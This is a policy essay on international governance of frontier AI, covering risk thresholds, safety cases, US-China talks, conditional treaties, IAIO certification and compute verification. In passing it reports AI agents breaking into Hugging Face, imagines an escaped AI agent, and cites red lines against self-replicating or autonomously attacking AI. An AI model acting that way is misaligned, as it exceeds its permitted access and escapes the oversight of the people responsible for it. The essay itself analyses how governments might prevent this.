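The experts wanted a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (average score 1.25), but they were split on whether a model that crosses it should automatically be kept off the market (average score 0), mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates. One participant in the consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

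Private-sector experts were less keen than other participants on the 2024 proposal to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, giving it an average score of −0.08 compared with 0.70. Companies may have practical objections, but they also have more freedom when a capability threshold isn't based on a risk figure.

These scores are weak evidence about world opinion. About 60 per cent of the experts who gave their location were in the United States, Britain or France. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett helped write the proposal that some of the questions tested.

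### Can governments manage without an exact number?

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a panel during the 2025 Paris summit at which some participants objected that frontier AI is too new and too general for limits like those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began discussing thresholds. The reply is fair, although a reactor, unlike frontier AI, stays in one place and has a single main purpose.

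A regulator could set limits by order of magnitude, since it doesn't need a precise estimate if every plausible estimate is on the same side of the limit. Even the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times the proportional limit for a million deaths. The two groups in the tournament could therefore agree that AI exceeds that limit without resolving their disagreement. Their forecasts rest on judgement and cover all AI development, not one company, so they don't justify halting any particular model. The method also fails when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit.

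Governments could also agree on capability thresholds before they agree on any probability. *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends interim thresholds based on expert consensus, which governments would refine as the evidence improves. It notes that regulators have done this for radiation and food safety. Western and Chinese scientists had already proposed shared "red lines" in March 2024. Under these, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

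Such lines need precise tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and governments that had adopted the line on cyberattacks would now be arguing about whether the damage was serious enough to cross it. Capability thresholds are still the most practical shared limit for now, because a Chinese and an American laboratory can run the same test without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

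When the evidence is unclear, whether a model can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and credible estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The developer can release the model if the government has to prove it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it is safe. The developer knows the model best and earns the profits, so it should carry the burden for the most dangerous abilities. For ordinary abilities, the same rule would block many harmless products, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster.

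A developer could meet that burden with a safety case, like the one carmakers must provide under the global rules for automated driving. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. A developer might claim that its model can't help a novice make a weapon, and offer as evidence a trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The developer would then have to argue that the trial's participants and tasks resemble the real danger. Once a model does help novices, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, which is harder.

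The reliability of a safety case depends on the people who check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that careless work on the aircraft's safety case had left the danger undetected. For AI, reviewers would need access to the model and enough time to challenge the developer's reasoning. Each approval should lapse when the model changes substantially.

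### Who may accept a risk for people abroad?

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate authority to set risk thresholds, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set them through a democratic process. This works fairly well for a nuclear plant. The US goal for a plant's risk to society covers people within 50 miles, nearly all of whom live under the government that sets the goal. But an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere, including many who have no vote in the developer's country.

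Suppose country A has 4 per cent of the world's population and hosts a developer whose work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing a million people, spread evenly across the world. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year, 4 in country A and 96 abroad. Under the same limit on expected deaths, a regulator that counted only its own residents could accept 25 times as much risk as one that counted everybody. It could ignore nearly all the potential victims even if it followed a fully democratic process.

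Requiring every country's consent would give each government a veto, including governments that don't represent their own people. It would also ignore the people who would gain, since a medicine developed with AI could save lives in countries that had no say in building the AI. Under a 1991 convention among mostly European countries, a government planning a project that could seriously damage a neighbour's environment must notify and consult that neighbour, but doesn't need its consent.

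A similar duty would suit AI. The host government would give deaths abroad the same weight as deaths at home, publish the risk limit it applied and answer objections from other countries. This falls short of consent, but people in those countries now can't even find out what risk someone has accepted for them.

### Can benefits outweigh a risk of extinction?

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to weigh AI's harms against its benefits, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. Shipping regulators did something similar when they used airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society receives for each death it tolerates, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

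The method fails for extinction. In cost-benefit analysis, a policy commonly passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but extinction leaves no winners and nobody to compensate. Extending the British benchmark proportionally to all 8 billion people gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. That figure counts only people now alive, and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the generations who would never be born.

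A rule that allows no extinction risk isn't workable either, because nobody can show that the risk from AI is zero, and doing without AI also has dangers. Suppose other threats, such as pandemics, carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a century. If advanced AI would halve that chance while adding a risk of 1 in 10,000, a person who cared only about human survival should want to build it.

The risk of extinction can therefore reasonably be weighed against other threats to survival, but not against higher incomes or more convenient software. Developers who claim that AI will prevent pandemics should have to support that claim as carefully as their claims about safety.

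They should also have to compare building the system now with building it later. In the example, a five-year delay would give up a 1 in 40,000 improvement in humanity's chance of survival. If developers used those years to halve AI's own risk, they would improve that chance by 1 in 20,000, so waiting would be safer. A country that waited alone would gain much less, because a laboratory elsewhere could build the system without first reducing the risk.

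## Which routes to common rules are open now?

A country gains little by slowing its own laboratories if a laboratory elsewhere carries on, so governments that want AI developed more carefully have to commit to this together. They could write shared technical standards, accept each other's tests of AI models, or build on the recent talks between the United States and China. More ambitiously, they could sign a treaty that takes effect only when certain conditions are met, or set up a body that certifies countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a body, the International AI Organization (IAIO).

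The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | What it binds | Who must join | How others check compliance | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Nobody, until a law or contract requires them | A few large markets | Private auditors | About three years per standard |
| Accepting each other's tests | Institutes that agree to share results | Countries with capable testers, and developers willing to take part | Repeating part of a test | Months for joint tests, years for legal recognition |
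| US-China agreement | Two governments | Both | No method announced so far | Weeks for a promise, much longer for inspections |
| Conditional treaty | All members, once the conditions are met | The countries that the conditions require | Inspections, and a body that decides whether the conditions are met | Years, unless governments negotiate it in advance |
| IAIO | Governments, which then regulate companies | Large markets, chip suppliers and, ideally, the leading AI powers | Audits of governments | Probably years |

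### Standards and shared tests

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard. Its standards are voluntary, but governments often write them into law. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations for products on international standards where these would work. Those rules cover goods, and a model offered over the internet probably counts as a service, so they would have less effect on the models that matter most here.

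In 2023, ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it has assigned responsibilities and assessed its risks, and that it keeps reviewing them. The certificate describes how the company is organised, so Brazil's government couldn't use it to find out whether the company's newest model can help someone make a weapon.

Standards are better suited to details that countries have no reason to fight over, such as the fields in an incident report or a way of identifying model versions so that two governments know they are discussing the same one. American and Chinese experts already work together on ISO's AI committee. But large companies, unlike most small countries, can spare staff for years of meetings, so they have a good deal of influence over the text of the standards.

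Government AI institutes could move faster. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and the members have since dropped "safety" from its name. China is not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results.

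Japan could accept a British finding that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, yet still decide for itself whether to allow the model's sale. While countries disagree about how much risk to accept, it is better for them to share findings and make their own decisions.

Sharing would also save developers work. Suppose a full test takes 20 weeks of a developer's staff time. If ten institutes each ran one, the developer would spend 200 weeks. If one institute ran the full test and the other nine each needed two weeks to check whatever seemed new or doubtful, the developer would spend 38 weeks. But the network can't make a developer take part, so this route depends on national laws or the developer's goodwill.

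### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI dialogue then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this remarkable given how fast AI was developing.

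China's foreign ministry confirmed that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in May 2026 to restart talks between the US and China on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the talks took place in September. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

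Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two governments' accounts of the September and November meetings overlap only partly. The Chinese column below draws on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) for September and state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) for November.

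| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Xi said the two sides could continue their dialogue |
| Incidents (September) | A channel between the governments | Xi called for joint work against misuse, without mentioning a channel |
| Military decisions (November) | Humans must be involved | Nothing specific; AI must always remain under human control |
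| "Guardrails" (November) | Trump said the leaders had agreed to have some | No mention |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said both leaders thought such guardrails would be good but hadn't discussed a definition. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The presidents may well agree that some limits are desirable, but neither government has published an agreed limit.

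The report about military decisions comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and is more specific, but he described the agreement in two ways in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If an officer ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would satisfy the second version but perhaps not the first. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

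Two presidents can make a promise quickly, but the promise then depends on them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump leaves office in January 2029, so the two governments would have to turn the promise into written procedures before then if they want the next administration to inherit it.

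The incident channel is probably the most useful result so far, since it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But it connects only those two governments, so it would not have helped Australia with the Medicare breach.

### A treaty that waits for conditions

A government may be willing to restrain its developers only if its rivals do the same. Suppose that adopting strict rules on frontier models alone would cost country A $40 billion a year, mostly in business lost to country B, and bring A safety benefits worth $10 billion a year. If B adopted the rules too, A's cost would fall to $10 billion and its safety benefit would rise to $30 billion. A would lose $30 billion a year by acting alone and gain $20 billion a year by acting with B. If a treaty takes effect only after both countries ratify it, A can ratify it without risking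 the $30 billion loss.

How soon a treaty takes effect depends heavily on the conditions it sets. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed ratification by 11 countries that together used about two-thirds of the chemicals it covered. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it. The 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries. Two of them, the United States and China, have not ratified it, so the treaty still isn't in force 30 years later.

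An AI treaty could take effect once countries with, say, 90 per cent of the computing power used to train frontier models had joined. No small country could then block it, but the United States still could, and its president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

Conditions can also concern the technology. Scholefield and colleagues, in the review of treaty proposals mentioned earlier, suggest that AI institutes should audit any development above a computing threshold and have the authority to pause it if the risk is unacceptable. Governments might accept a strict rule more easily if it applied only to models that nobody has built yet, because they would give up nothing today and none of them could be sure of building one first.

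But the country that gets there first will have the most to lose from a pause, and may then dispute the test. So the treaty would have to name the test and the people who judge the result before anyone knew which country they would affect.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would give common rules the backing of trade. Their scheme works like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for frontier AI, starting with the risks on which there is enough consensus.
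2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the country's oversight meets the standards and, if it does, certifies the country. It doesn't certify companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They can also stop exporting the inputs for AI, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.
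6. After a period of notice, a country may have to enforce these bans itself in order to keep its certificate.

The scheme is partly modelled on aviation, where governments are audited. National regulators would oversee the companies, partly so that a developer's secrets can stay in its home country. A country without enough inspectors could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit, which seems optimistic, though they add that a smaller group could start and let others join later.

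Step 6 deals with a common problem with sanctions. Each country would like the others to stop trading with the offender while it keeps trading itself. Under this rule, a country that keeps trading with the offender loses its own certificate, and with it the right to trade AI freely with the other members.

### Would the bans work against a leading AI power?

An invented example shows how far step 6 can help. Ten countries each gain $2 billion a year from AI trade with each of the other nine, and $10 billion a year from AI trade with one leading AI power. The ten consider certification, but the leading power refuses to join.

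| Situation | Yearly gain from AI trade for each country described |
|---|---|
| No certification scheme | $28 billion |
| All ten join and cut off the power | $18 billion |
| One of the ten leaves and trades only with the power | $10 billion |
| Six of the ten leave together | $20 billion for each of the six |

Once all ten have joined, no country wants to leave on its own, because it would give up $18 billion to get $10 billion. But six countries that left together would each be $2 billion better off. The remaining four would have only $6 billion each from trade among themselves, so they would probably follow. A leading power could start such a group exit by offering several members a good deal at the same time.

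Getting started is harder still, because joining costs each country $10 billion a year in lost trade. The ten would join only if they valued the extra safety at more than that, or expected the power to give in. If the power also earns $10 billion a year from each of the ten, it would lose $100 billion a year, and would give in if following the rules cost less. But a government that thought the rules would hand its rival the lead in AI might easily put their cost above $100 billion a year.

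The US could also retaliate. Trump threatened the EU with a trade investigation over a fine on Google, and a ban on American AI would be a far bigger provocation. The record of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and is one of the bodies the IAIO is modelled on, isn't encouraging. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but then turned down Ukraine's requests to put Russia on its blacklist.

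The bans also have gaps that have nothing to do with power:

- A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a washing machine with the help of an uncertified model.
- Anyone can download an open-weight model from an uncertified country, and no goods cross a border.
- The scheme covers civilian AI only. A government could move its riskiest project into a military programme.

The design would work much better against a country like the tenth one in the earlier example, which attracts laboratories with lax rules. Such a country usually depends on foreign markets more than they depend on its AI, and it can't make its own advanced chips. If the United States and China both joined, the IAIO could probably hold most other countries to the standards. It would struggle to enforce anything against the most important laboratories if neither joined. Most of the scheme's strength would therefore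 come from an agreement between the two countries.

### Can governments check on each other?

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Rivals that signed an AI agreement would face the same temptation to cheat.

Large training runs are at least hard to hide. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need

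10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With cooling, the chips would use around 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 35,000 American homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, but not whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer with chips three times as fast would need only a third as many.

Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of AI chips, each with its own identification number, so that governments know who owns them. The register would also have to record who rents the chips, because a company can rent chips in another country without owning any. Inspectors might still need to see a data centre's records, and the country being inspected will worry that they are there to steal its technology. Trager and colleagues call for special care to prevent this.

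How much checking an agreement needs depends on what it forbids. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can see it the same day, so the United States and China could exchange promises about weights without inspectors. A country that suffers an AI attack can tell whether anyone warned it. Internal use of a model is much harder to see from outside. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder still to verify, since an army could remove the human step by changing its software on the first day of a war. The agreement that Bessent announced, which the Chinese accounts don't mention, concerns this last kind of promise.

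### Chips as a reward or a weapon

The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules also restrict chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

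Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead could also help in negotiations, since China has more reason to bargain if it wants something the United States controls. But under the IAIO, a country would get access to chips by following the safety rules. That offer gives China no reason to comply if it expects the United States to withhold the best chips anyway.

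The offer may also be losing its value. According to The Straits Times, Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, while it builds its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. There is reason to negotiate sooner, because if he is wrong, or once China catches up, the United States will have less to trade for a safety agreement, and a chip register that relies on American manufacturers will miss more of the world's chips.

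### Countries with no frontier laboratory

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model, but their people face the same danger. Their governments may suspect that common rules are meant to keep them behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons if they promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to have any. India called this discriminatory and never joined. A ban on publishing dangerous model weights could seem similarly discriminatory to a country that relies on free Chinese models because it can't afford American ones.

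Trager and colleagues try to meet this objection by proposing seats on the IAIO's board for countries without frontier AI and an international body to spread safe AI technology. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft, which won't help persuade those who distrust the big companies. A narrow rule would probably persuade more governments than a board seat would, as long as it didn't restrict ordinary open-weight models.

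Some of these countries have more influence than it seems. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Others have large markets or host data centres. The hosts could lose that advantage, since Trump said in November that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

Every United Nations member state can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and can't impose rules. The UN has also created a 40-member scientific panel to advise governments, although the United States voted against the appointments. The UN is therefore a poor place to negotiate limits on American AI laboratories for now, but countries without laboratories could use it to agree on what warnings they want and press for them together.

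The G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. As host, the United States has narrowed the agenda to a few economic priorities and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). Trump and Xi are likely to meet there. In July, sources cited in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) already saw the summit mainly as the setting for that meeting. A new step between the two presidents is more likely in Miami than an AI agreement among all G20 members.

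### One central body or several?

A single organisation for AI would have clear advantages. A small foreign ministry can follow one set of meetings but not six. A central body could also notice when two agreements contradict each other, and governments couldn't take a dispute to whichever body was most likely to agree with them.

A central body would need both China and the United States from the start, but China isn't in the network of AI institutes and the United States opposed the UN's panel. Either country could therefore hold up all of the central body's work, including work that nobody objects to. With several bodies, the institutes can keep testing while the UN debates, and American and Chinese officials can talk about incidents without waiting for either. If one body fails or falls under the control of a few governments, the others remain.

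*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, the study of international regimes cited earlier, finds risks in both centralised and decentralised governance, and warns that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. Having several bodies can also fail if each assumes that another is handling a problem. Governments can reduce that risk by assigning each common duty to a named body. For example, the institutes could compare tests, ISO could write the format for incident reports, and the UN could keep a list of the office in each country that receives them.

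Certification is the exception, because if governments ever make trade depend on it, they will need one certifier or a single standard that all certifiers apply. Otherwise a country with lax rules could apply to the most lenient certifier, just as some shipowners choose the most lenient registry.
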